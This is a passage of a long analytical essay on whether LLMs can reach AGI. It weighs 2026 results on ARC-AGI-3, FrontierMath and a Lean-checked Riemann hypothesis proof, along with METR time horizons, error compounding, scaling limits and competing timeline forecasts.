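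The games do not test every kind of novelty. They assume only basic ideas that every player already has, so players learn new combinations of familiar concepts, as with the fictional legal systems in CL-bench. A developer could also train a model on thousands of home-made games in the same style, which would make the hidden games more similar to its training data. We can't tell from Astra's score how much of its success came from such practice.

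Chollet said in spring 2026 that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The top score on the standard harness then rose more than a hundredfold in about six months. ARC Prize's report on Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, calls the result a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but does not claim that Astra is AGI. One reason it gives is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation. People still quote Chollet's remark about a dead end, but he made it long before these results.

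### Mathematics as a harder test

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. When the tier opened in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch later corrected errors in the problems and cut the set from 50 to 43. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in the corrected set (97.6%). It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

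Open problems are a stricter test than benchmarks, whose answers are already known, because no solution to an open problem can be in the training data. In late 2025 the mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved one without help, using techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry than usual (The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*). In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes this as the first somewhat famous problem that an LLM had resolved.

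OpenAI followed in October with 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, and Understanding AI counts 706 significant results in them. One manuscript proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which is the most famous open problem in mathematics. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said he had never expected to see the weaker form proved in his lifetime (Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*).

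A collection of successes does not show how often the model failed. AI solved only two of the 68 open Erdős problems in one set within a fixed budget. Some of the October manuscripts were also easier to trust than others. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI acknowledged that the others could contain errors, TNW reported. In late November mathematicians still had thousands of pages of AI-generated proofs to work through.

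The most thoroughly documented check is of a later result, a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed with Claude and published on 20 November. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, specifies where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean.

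A Lean proof can go wrong if it proves a slightly different statement, relies on an extra assumption or exploits a bug in the checker. Checker bugs had become a more serious danger because AI models had found several during 2026, as Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche*. He had just built a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers dealt with each danger. They took the statement of the hypothesis from Lean's standard library, where experts had already vetted it, and used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. They then ran the proof through several checkers written by different people in different languages. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that the proof relied on only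 the three standard axioms. Within a day, the Lean community declared full confidence in the proof.

Few people had expected this. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050 only about a month earlier. The result is very hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Marcus's claim, in which networks fail at anything not already in their training data. It is consistent with a looser reading, in which networks can combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, but that reading rules out much less.

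Claude worked with Levent Alpöge, whose account Mowshowitz reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says he came up with the plan to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified setting and found the right place to apply them. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. It is therefore strong evidence of what an expert and an LLM can do together, but weaker evidence of what the LLM could have done alone.

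### Solving a problem and inventing a concept

A model can solve a very hard problem without inventing a new concept. Tao had said in March that mathematicians valued the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. The argument Alpöge describes sounds more like a new connection. He says it descends from Sergei Stepanov's method for proving an analogous result in another setting, and that it draws on an astounding amount of mathematics.

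Nobody can yet be sure whether the proof contains a new concept, because it was published in a form that people can hardly read. One specialist told Quanta that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person". The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026), which should make it easier to study. If the proof contains a new concept, mathematicians should be able to extract a definition and use it on other problems, as they did with Cayley's matrices. That would be the best evidence so far against Byrnes's prediction that a model with fixed weights cannot build new concepts on top of one another.

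Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that mathematicians produce new conjectures while struggling with old ones, guided by an intuition they call taste. The famous AI results of 2026 all answer questions that people had posed. They show that AI can find answers nobody knew, but they are poor evidence about whether it can start a new field.

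Mathematics may also suit LLMs unusually well, because RLVR needs answers that a program can check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expects the same methods to work for "anything you can definitely test". Understanding AI suggests that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens trying to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity, without success. This was only one attempt, and physicists have not solved the problem either, but it illustrates the difficulty of working on questions whose answers a program cannot check, since only experiments can settle whether such a theory is true.

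### Combining networks with symbols

Marcus suggests that forms of deep learning that work better with symbols may eventually succeed where LLMs fail, and he doesn't think researchers should abandon neural networks. A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network, which recognises patterns and makes guesses, with a symbolic part, which applies exact rules to explicit symbols. For example, a one-line program that returns its input copies 1111 as easily as 1110, whichever numbers its author tested it on.

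Program synthesis, the approach Chollet favours, looks for a program that reproduces a set of examples. For an ARC-AGI-2 task, the solver would search for a short program that turns every first grid into its partner, then run it on the new grid. A common way to choose between candidates is to minimise

length of the program + length of the corrections it needs.

A program that lists the examples needs no corrections but is long. One that captures the rule is short and needs few corrections, so it is more likely to work on a new grid.

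The difficulty is the number of candidate programs. With 50 possible instructions, there are about 10^17 programs of ten steps. If a network could narrow the choice to the three most promising instructions at each step, only about 59,000 programs would remain, and a computer could run each one to check whether it was right.

Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, tested how far the symbolic part can get alone. Their program AlexNot has no neural network, only pattern-matching rules that people designed. It solved 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC's neural system, it scored 31.5% on the competition leaderboard. NVARC alone had won the 2025 competition with 24%, but the two scores may cover different tasks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The paper shows most clearly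 that symbolic search can be very cheap, but it is self-published, and AlexNot's scores, both alone and with NVARC, are far below those of current LLMs.

LLMs that write and run code already fit the basic description of a hybrid. Poetiq's system performed program synthesis by having an LLM propose programs and revise them based on their results. AlphaProof paired a network with a proof checker, and Alpöge relied on the same division of labour. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes modern AI models as "fuzzy and statistical" and Lean's checker as part of an older, strictly literal style of computing.

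When ARC Prize let Astra run code during the ARC-AGI-3 games, it built a small set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and for predicting where patrols would go. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. This closely resembles the explicit, testable and correctable model of the world that advocates of neurosymbolic AI have asked for.

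In 2025, Marcus granted that LLMs can make up for some of their weaknesses by writing Python code, but said that even this was unreliable. The LLM still writes the program, and the interpreter will run it even if it is wrong. A more thorough hybrid would store its general knowledge as explicit rules, so that a correction to one rule would apply everywhere. Today's LLMs store most of their knowledge in their weights, where nobody can reliably make such a correction.

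Astra's results on the standard harness make it less clear that a separate symbolic part is necessary. Astra had no code to run there, but it invented a compact notation to keep track of the state of each game and the moves it planned. The symbols were only text, and the network applied them itself.

Marcus may therefore be right that general intelligence needs symbols but wrong that this puts it far away. LLMs can already use programming languages and proof checkers, without a successor approach. These tools help most when a task has exact rules or a result that a program can check. In a lawsuit, for example, an LLM could write a program to calculate the damages, but it would have no comparable way to check whether a judge will find its argument persuasive.

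## Completing long tasks, and how long scaling can continue

A lawsuit also takes months, and a mistake in the first week can spoil the work that follows. LeCun thinks mistakes of this kind rule LLMs out. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, called LLMs "doomed" because they write one token at a time. Let e be the chance that any one token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

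(1 − e)^n.

The same formula applies to the steps of a task. A model that gets 1% of steps wrong has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and about one chance in 23,000 of completing 1,000. LeCun adds on his slide that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still calling LLMs doomed at a seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

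### When errors compound

The formula holds only if each step has the same chance of error regardless of earlier steps, and no later step can repair an error. LeCun himself called the first condition, independence, a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). Miranda accepts the algebra in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) and says the open question is whether real systems meet the assumptions.

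The assumption that errors can't be repaired is the weaker of the two. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a formal version of the argument, has to build this assumption into its mathematics by measuring the distance between two texts so that adding words never brings them closer. But a reasoning model often corrects a wrong line it has written, and the error then does no harm if only the final answer counts.

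Many tokens also matter very little. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement that only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. If a model makes serious errors only on those tokens, and gets 1% of them wrong, a 100-token answer is correct 91% of the time, compared with 37% if every token carried that risk. A 1,000-token answer is correct only 40% of the time, so accuracy still decays exponentially, but more slowly. For the decay to be slower than exponential, the number of decisive tokens would have to grow more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues propose that it does, but they have not fitted their model to data.

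Errors can also compound faster than LeCun's formula predicts. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But without written reasoning, even the best model, with 32 billion weights, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. When the researchers edited the earlier turns to contain more mistakes, the models made more mistakes in later turns, and larger models were no less prone to this.

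Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. In a harder version that required many steps in a single turn, GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps and the next best model 432. Sinha and colleagues also point out that compounding makes small improvements valuable. With an accuracy of p per step, a model has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, though on a test of single steps the improvement is only 0.9 percentage points.

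Checking has a similar effect. If a model makes errors on 1% of steps but catches and repairs 90% of them, only 0.1% of steps end in a lasting error, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Its chance of completing 1,000 steps is still only 37%, so checking has to catch and repair a larger share of errors as tasks get longer to keep the success rate from falling.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed one way to do this on the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle on which the reasoning models in Apple's study failed at about eight discs. They used 20 discs, which take 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to a small LLM handled each move and saw only the current position, so earlier mistakes could not mislead it. The program repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. It also threw away badly formatted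 or otherwise suspicious responses, because such responses are more likely to contain other errors. If each vote is right with probability p and there is one rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p at 99%, a lead of three votes gives about a one-in-three chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error, and a lead of four raises that to about 99%. The system completed every move correctly.

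Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. When a model misunderstands the task, most of its votes will contain the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues also divided the task into steps for their system in advance. Working out those steps is much of the difficulty in a lawsuit or a research project. The experiment shows that LLMs can carry out very long procedures, but it leaves open whether they can manage a long project that nobody has divided up for them.

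### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, tries to measure performance on tasks that can't easily be split into independent parts. Its typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

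METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. METR assumes that an agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

and finds the values of h and β that best fit the results. The 50% time horizon is h, the length of task on which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task and not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

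*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks. Its new table gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), 214 for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the new table, calculated that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, or doubling about every 110 days.

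In March 2026 METR removed a mistaken penalty on steep curves from its fitting procedure, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its test set has only about 230 tasks, and none of them takes a person more than 30 hours.

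The earlier values are uncertain too. METR says its intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, mainly because the results depend heavily on which tasks are included. For Opus 4.6, that would mean a range of 6 to 24 hours. If METR counts only the tasks it has kept private, the estimate falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from a few public tasks that involve making a program run better. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and Opus 4.6 is good at such tasks elsewhere.

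Errors of this size affect a forecast less than the assumed pace of doubling does. The gap between 12 hours and 7 hours 11 minutes is about three-quarters of a doubling, so it moves the trend by less than three months at the recent pace of one doubling every 110 days, and by about five months at the older pace of one every seven months. From 12 hours in February 2026, a horizon of one working month (about 167 hours) is 3.8 doublings away. A model would reach it around April 2027 at the recent pace and in the spring of 2028 at the older one.

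A horizon of a month would not mean that AI could do any job for a month. METR's professionals start each task without background knowledge, like a new contractor, and somebody who knows the project would often be much faster. The tasks also come with clear instructions and a program that scores the result, which most jobs lack. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizon lengths.

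### Testing the constant failure rate

Time horizons can be used to test LeCun's formula. If an agent has the same chance of ruining its work in every minute, its 50% horizon should be ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1, times as long as its 80% horizon. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 10.7. METR's interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Even the low end is about four times the 80% horizon estimate, above the predicted 3.1, although that estimate is also uncertain.

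With a constant failure rate, an 80% horizon of 27 minutes implies a 50% horizon of only 84 minutes. Opus 4.5 therefore did much better on long tasks than one would predict from its record on short ones.

One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for a model. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon is one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each half. Across all the tasks, its 80% horizon is 40 minutes and its 50% horizon is three hours, a ratio of 4.5. METR's results for GPT-5 show this kind of pattern. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

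Part of the mismatch comes from the way METR fits its curves. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the whole fitted curve shallower, lowering the 80% horizon and raising the 50% one. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to a little over 2 hours, so the ratio between them dropped from roughly 10 to roughly 4. Errors in the human timings also lower the 80% horizon and raise the 50% one.

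If failures cluster in particular tasks, an agent won't necessarily fail a task just because it is long. But retrying doesn't help with a task the agent fails every time, so its developers have to find out what it lacks. Agents also still need to be reliable. With a constant failure rate, a 50% horizon of 12 hours would mean a 99% horizon of only about 10 minutes, and with a shallower curve it would be even shorter. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks to measure them, but it expects them to grow at about the same rate as the horizons it does report.

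### Benchmark scores and paid work

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index tracks progress on a wider range of tests. It estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulty together, which puts many benchmarks on one scale, in arbitrary units, and allows comparisons between models that never took the same tests. The best score was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is a rise of about 9 points a year over the first interval and 16 over the last. The index shows no sign so far that progress has slowed, but it only covers abilities that someone has built a benchmark for.

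Results from paid work are less impressive. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

We would expect such a gap if AI speeds up only part of a job. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed to release a program, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, releases rise by about 30%. Making the writing instantaneous would raise them by only 56%. The results therefore show that a large gain on one kind of task can have a small economic effect until AI can do the surrounding work too, not that the models are bad at programming.

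### What further scaling needs

Trends in time horizons and benchmark scores can continue only if whatever drives them continues, and much of the progress has come from more computation and data.

Human text is the scarcest input. Pre-training takes computation of roughly 6 × weights × tokens, and DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that developers get the best results by increasing weights and tokens in equal proportion. A hundredfold increase in computation therefore requires about ten times as much text. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the supply of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. This supply is 20 times what Meta used for Llama 3, enough for about 400 times as much computation.

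Sutskever, Silver and Sutton see the limit on data as a reason to change methods. Others expect developers to get round it by repeating text, generating synthetic data or relying more on reinforcement learning. Scott Alexander observes that researchers have kept finding ways past such limits, but says nobody knows how long they can continue.

Chip and electricity supplies should limit scaling later. In 2024, Epoch AI concluded that a training run with 10,000 times GPT-4's computation would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power and chip production would be the first constraints after that. According to Epoch AI data cited in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months. Connecting a data centre to the grid can take years, so a lack of power may delay an individual company even when the world has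 enough.

Money may run short at about the same time. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AI, up 77% from 2025. Three more years of growth at that rate would bring their annual spending to about $4 trillion, more than a tenth of American GDP. Only enormous revenue from AI could pay for that. If spending stopped growing faster than the economy, computing power would grow mainly through better chips, so scaling would continue in the 2030s but much more slowly than in the 2020s.

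Reinforcement learning may reach its limit sooner. It began as a tiny part of training, so developers could increase it enormously without adding much to the total. If it uses 1% as much computation as pre-training, making it ten times larger raises the total by about 9%. Once it uses as much as pre-training, the same tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. Toby Ord estimated in 2025 that developers had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while no more than doubling the total cost of training. He calculated that another increase of that size would take a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year. He thought it would improve models only about as much as one new generation of GPT had.

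Ord's figures assume that developers get no more out of each unit of computation than they did in 2025. Better training methods would reduce the cost, but they would have to reduce it by a factor of many thousands to make the whole increase affordable. *METR Time Horizons* accepts the same reasoning about costs but concludes only that horizon growth will slow to its earlier pace in 2026 or 2027, and still gives a median of three years to AGI. Epoch AI's index had not slowed by September 2026, but this is weak evidence against Ord, who expects appreciable slowing only from 2027.

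### A sceptic's forecast from 2025

In *A Bear Case*, published in March 2025, the LessWrong writer Thane Ruthenis predicted that no known way of improving LLMs would lead to AGI. He expected pre-training to bring smaller and smaller gains, and reinforcement learning to produce reliable tools for fixed tasks without generalising much beyond problems whose answers are easy to check. He argued that LLMs can solve problems whose solutions are in their training data, and close variations on those problems, and that they seem more general only because people don't know what the data contains.

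Ruthenis's predictions about mathematics were his least accurate. He thought that longer reasoning would probably not lead to AI solving mathematics, and that reports of AI producing innovations by itself would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. He did expect AI to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, which was too early, though AI beat its hardest tier in September 2026. The Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is neither misleading nor a close variation on a known solution. Ruthenis could fairly reply that an expert supplied the plan for it. But he also wrote in 2025 that AI solving mathematics might invalidate the rest of his predictions. AI has not solved mathematics, but it has come much closer than he expected.

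He also said that LLMs were still as bad at staying on course through a long task as GPT-3.5 had been in 2022. METR's measurements contradict this for software. Ruthenis had anticipated the objection and answered that METR's tasks were unrealistically tidy, which METR acknowledges. However, untidiness would have to account for a roughly 200-fold increase in the measured horizon between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6.

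Other predictions are harder to score. Ruthenis expected GPT-5 and GPT-6 to bring small conveniences and "meaningless benchmark jumps". The benchmark jumps were large, so the disagreement is now about what they mean. He was also writing about models trained with 1,000 or 10,000 times as much computation, and OpenAI has not shown that Astra is one of them. His view that LLMs would raise productivity mostly as tools, and by less than enthusiasts claimed, fits the study of programmers well. His claim that reinforcement learning won't generalise to fields where results are hard to check remains open, since the most striking successes since then have been in mathematics and programming.

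Ruthenis, one of the more thorough sceptics, still guessed that the few missing insights would take only 5 to 15 years, which puts AGI between 2030 and 2040. He also accepted that the new approach might be only a slight change to the LLM.

### Guessing when a curve will flatten

Even people who accept METR's numbers often object that exponential growth always ends in an S-curve, or sigmoid, which rises steeply and then levels off. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, from May 2026, Alexander agrees that growth must level off eventually but denies that anyone can tell from this when it will. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to stabilise, but they kept falling. Energy forecasters predicted year after year that solar power's growth would level off, and it didn't. Early in 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to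 METR's data and forecast a slowdown, but the next model released was well above their forecast.

METR's data cannot yet show whether the trend is exponential or an S-curve that will level off. When an exponential reaches 5 hours, the matching S-curve is at 4.8 hours if its ceiling is 100 hours, and at 4.98 hours if its ceiling is 1,000. Measurements that may be wrong by a factor of two cannot distinguish these curves, although a 100-hour ceiling would mean that LLMs never finish a three-week project. METR declines to fit an S-curve because tiny differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings.

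Alexander says that the best way to forecast a trend is to understand what causes it. For people who don't understand the cause, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it already has. In one common version, a trend that has lasted a years has an a/(a + x) chance of lasting at least x more years. Alexander dates the era of scaling from 2019, so a is 7, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

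That answer depends on which trend one counts. The faster growth in time horizons began in about 2024, so a is 2, and the same formula gives a 50% chance that it ends within two years. The rule also applies only if we know nothing about the causes, but we know that spending can't grow by 77% a year for long. A sceptic could add that Alexander chose cases where people expected a slowdown too early, and could have found others where they expected it too late. Processor speeds, for example, rose rapidly for decades before stalling in the mid-2000s.

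Still, he is right that anyone who predicts a slowdown should say what will cause it and when. Ord does this, unlike most people who mention S-curves. Forecasters who expect rapid progress have also been too cautious. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* calls its author's forecasts for software engineering much too conservative, a few weeks after she predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander also relies on METR's trend for his own timeline, but says he doesn't know how much AI will speed up its own development.

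One of his examples shows what might follow if LLMs level off. The airspeed record rose through several S-curves as engineers replaced propellers with turbojets and then with other engines, each time once the old design had neared its limit. The rise ended at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody wanted to pay for the next design. AI companies would have a much stronger commercial reason to pay for a successor to LLMs, unless investors had already lost their money.

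## From a research idea to a working system

A strong commercial reason to replace LLMs doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a replacement in time. The research pipeline consists of all the active programmes that might yield a successor approach or a missing component. For it to lead to AGI by a forecast date, some programme must find a new approach, the approach must be good enough for AGI, and developers must scale it up by that date. If each step had a 50% chance once the previous steps had succeeded, the chance of all three would be 12.5%.

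### Could seven years be enough?

In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the chance of AGI within seven years far lower, at well under 0.1%. Bouchard used a strict definition, under which an AGI must learn from as few examples as a person needs, and spent most of the post arguing that LLMs will not reach it. Near the end, Bouchard added that even if someone soon discovered a better paradigm, it was extremely unlikely to go from conception to a working AGI in seven years.

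Steven Byrnes replied the next day. He asked readers to imagine hearing about a kind of AI that existed only in a paper or two in 2018, when AI could not yet pass an 8th-grade science test. They are told that within seven years, people will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it and publish 40,000 papers about it, and that it will pass doctoral exams in every field and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He said LLMs did all this, though anyone in 2018 would have called it extremely unlikely.

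Byrnes doesn't think LLMs lead to AGI either, so he and Bouchard disagree only about how soon something else could. Bouchard answered that seven years had passed and LLMs still weren't AGI. Even people who expect LLMs to become AGI mostly think it will take another two to seven years, or 9 to 14 years from the first proof of concept. And if LLMs can't lead to AGI, their history shows that AI can make a lot of progress in seven years, but not that it can make enough to reach AGI.

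This is a good reply to anyone who treats the history of LLMs as proof that seven years is enough. No approach has yet gone from an obscure paper to AGI, so nobody knows how long that takes. But that ignorance doesn't justify a probability below 0.1% either. Byrnes pointed out that Bouchard needed a reason to think the chance of success within seven years was very low, and had only given reasons to think it wasn't very high. Byrnes would start near 50%, and said he wouldn't have bothered replying to a claim of "less than 20%". Even giving each of the three steps only a 10% chance yields 0.1%, which is higher than Bouchard's figure.

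Bouchard then said the estimate rested mainly on intuition from watching the field, and gave some examples of slower progress. Bouchard counted 41 years from the invention of backpropagation to AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning popular. Backpropagation is the standard method for working out how each weight contributed to an error. LeCun said in 2024 that his own plan, published in 2022, would take at least another decade and probably much more. Sutton gave a 25% chance that researchers would understand intelligence by 2030.

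Part of the disagreement is about when to start counting. Byrnes accepts that an approach takes much longer than seven years from its first obscure paper, and disputes only that it must take that long from its last, after which the results are too impressive to ignore. The right approach may already be ten years old and unknown because it hasn't done anything impressive yet. The distinction is reasonable but hard to use in a forecast, because nobody can tell which obscure paper is the last one until later.

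Researchers' own predictions don't settle the matter, because they can be wrong in either direction. Byrnes mentions that Wilbur Wright thought human flight was 50 years away, two years before he achieved it. Bouchard mentions that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, wrongly predicted that AI would soon take over radiology. This record is a reason to predict a wide range of dates, which makes any figure near zero harder to defend.

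Two of Bouchard's supporting points have also weakened since then. One was that the best AI systems scored under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, but the top score is now about 95%. The other was that researchers with unusual ideas can rarely get funding, but LeCun's AMI Labs and Silver's Ineffable Intelligence have since raised more than $1 billion each. The funding point may still hold for most such researchers, who are much less famous than LeCun and Silver.

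### Alexander's calculation

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Scott Alexander tries to estimate how long a successor to LLMs will take to arrive. He first asks how different from an LLM the first AGI would have to be, and compares the history of AI to an evolutionary tree. All of today's chatbots descend from the transformer. An AGI that doesn't might share only an older ancestor with them, such as deep learning (training networks with many layers), which he dates from 2010. He expects AGI to use some kind of neural network, because the brain is one. LeCun, for example, wants to replace LLMs but keep deep learning.

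He then applies Lindy's law. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so he expects an equally large advance in about nine more. He expects an advance as large as deep learning to take another 16 years.

These are medians, and the chance of a shorter wait follows from one assumption, that today is a random moment in the interval between two advances of similar size. If so, there is a 25% chance that today falls in the last quarter of the interval. At least three-quarters of the interval would then be over, and the time remaining would be at most a third of the time already elapsed. A third of nine years is three, so there is a 25% chance of another transformer-sized advance within three years. In general, if a years have passed, the chance of the next advance within r years is

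r / (a + r).

With a = 16, the chance reaches 25% after 5.3 years, which Alexander rounds to five. He concludes that even people who think AGI needs another advance of this size should give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years. That is about when many believers in LLMs expect AGI.

The same formula gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance will take more than 27 years. So Alexander's calculation is a good answer to people who are sure a new paradigm is far away, but it doesn't show that one is close.

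### Problems with the calculation

As with the scaling trend, the result depends heavily on which past event one chooses. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes written reasoning in 2024 and the multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network, in 1967. An advance as large as written reasoning would have a 25% chance of arriving within eight months, while one as large as the multi-layer perceptron would have the same chance of arriving within about 20 years. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* notes that Lindy's law has this weakness in general, because it doesn't define the thing whose age one is measuring. A sceptic who thinks AGI needs a change as basic as the invention of layered networks can get a much later date from Alexander's formula.

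The formula can also mislead when the last advance is recent. In 2018, one year after the transformer, it would have given an 89% chance of an equally large advance by 2026. Alexander still counts from 2017, so by his count none has come. This shows that the formula can produce high confidence from a single date, though one miss at those odds doesn't refute it.

We also know things about AI research that Lindy's law doesn't account for. Alexander thinks the law probably overestimates the wait for the next advance. Even if the easiest discoveries come first, he argues, fields usually attract more researchers as they age, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. AI has attracted researchers unusually fast.

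But if advances come at a constant rate, we should use a formula for constant rates. Alexander's list has four advances at least as basic as the transformer in about 70 years, or one every 17.5 years. At that rate, the chance of another within r years is 1 − e^(−r/17.5), which is 16% for three years and 25% for five. Lindy's law gives 25% and 36%. The faster growth in the number of researchers could justify moving back towards Alexander's numbers, or past them, but how far to move is a matter of judgement.

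The largest gap in the argument is between an advance as big as the transformer and one that leads to AGI. Anyone who thinks LLMs are a dead end already believes the transformer was not enough. If the next advance has an even chance of being enough, the 25% chance within three years falls to 12.5%, before allowing any time to scale it up.

Alexander also argues, without relying on Lindy's law, that companies have little reason to risk money on new paradigms while more computation still improves LLMs. If those improvements stopped, he says, companies would spend a few confused months trying existing proposals, find one that worked, and continue from where LLMs left off. He therefore recommends that even people who doubt LLMs will reach AGI extrapolate the progress of LLMs.

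This might happen, but only if a proposal is nearly ready. If the big companies neglect alternatives while LLMs keep improving, the alternatives may be immature when they are needed. In the history of AI, the next approach was sometimes ready and sometimes took decades.

### How long earlier approaches took

The table below lists some well-known approaches in the order researchers proposed them. The dates are approximate because most of the ideas had earlier versions and "leading systems" is a loose term.

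| Approach | Proposal | Use in leading systems | Years | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
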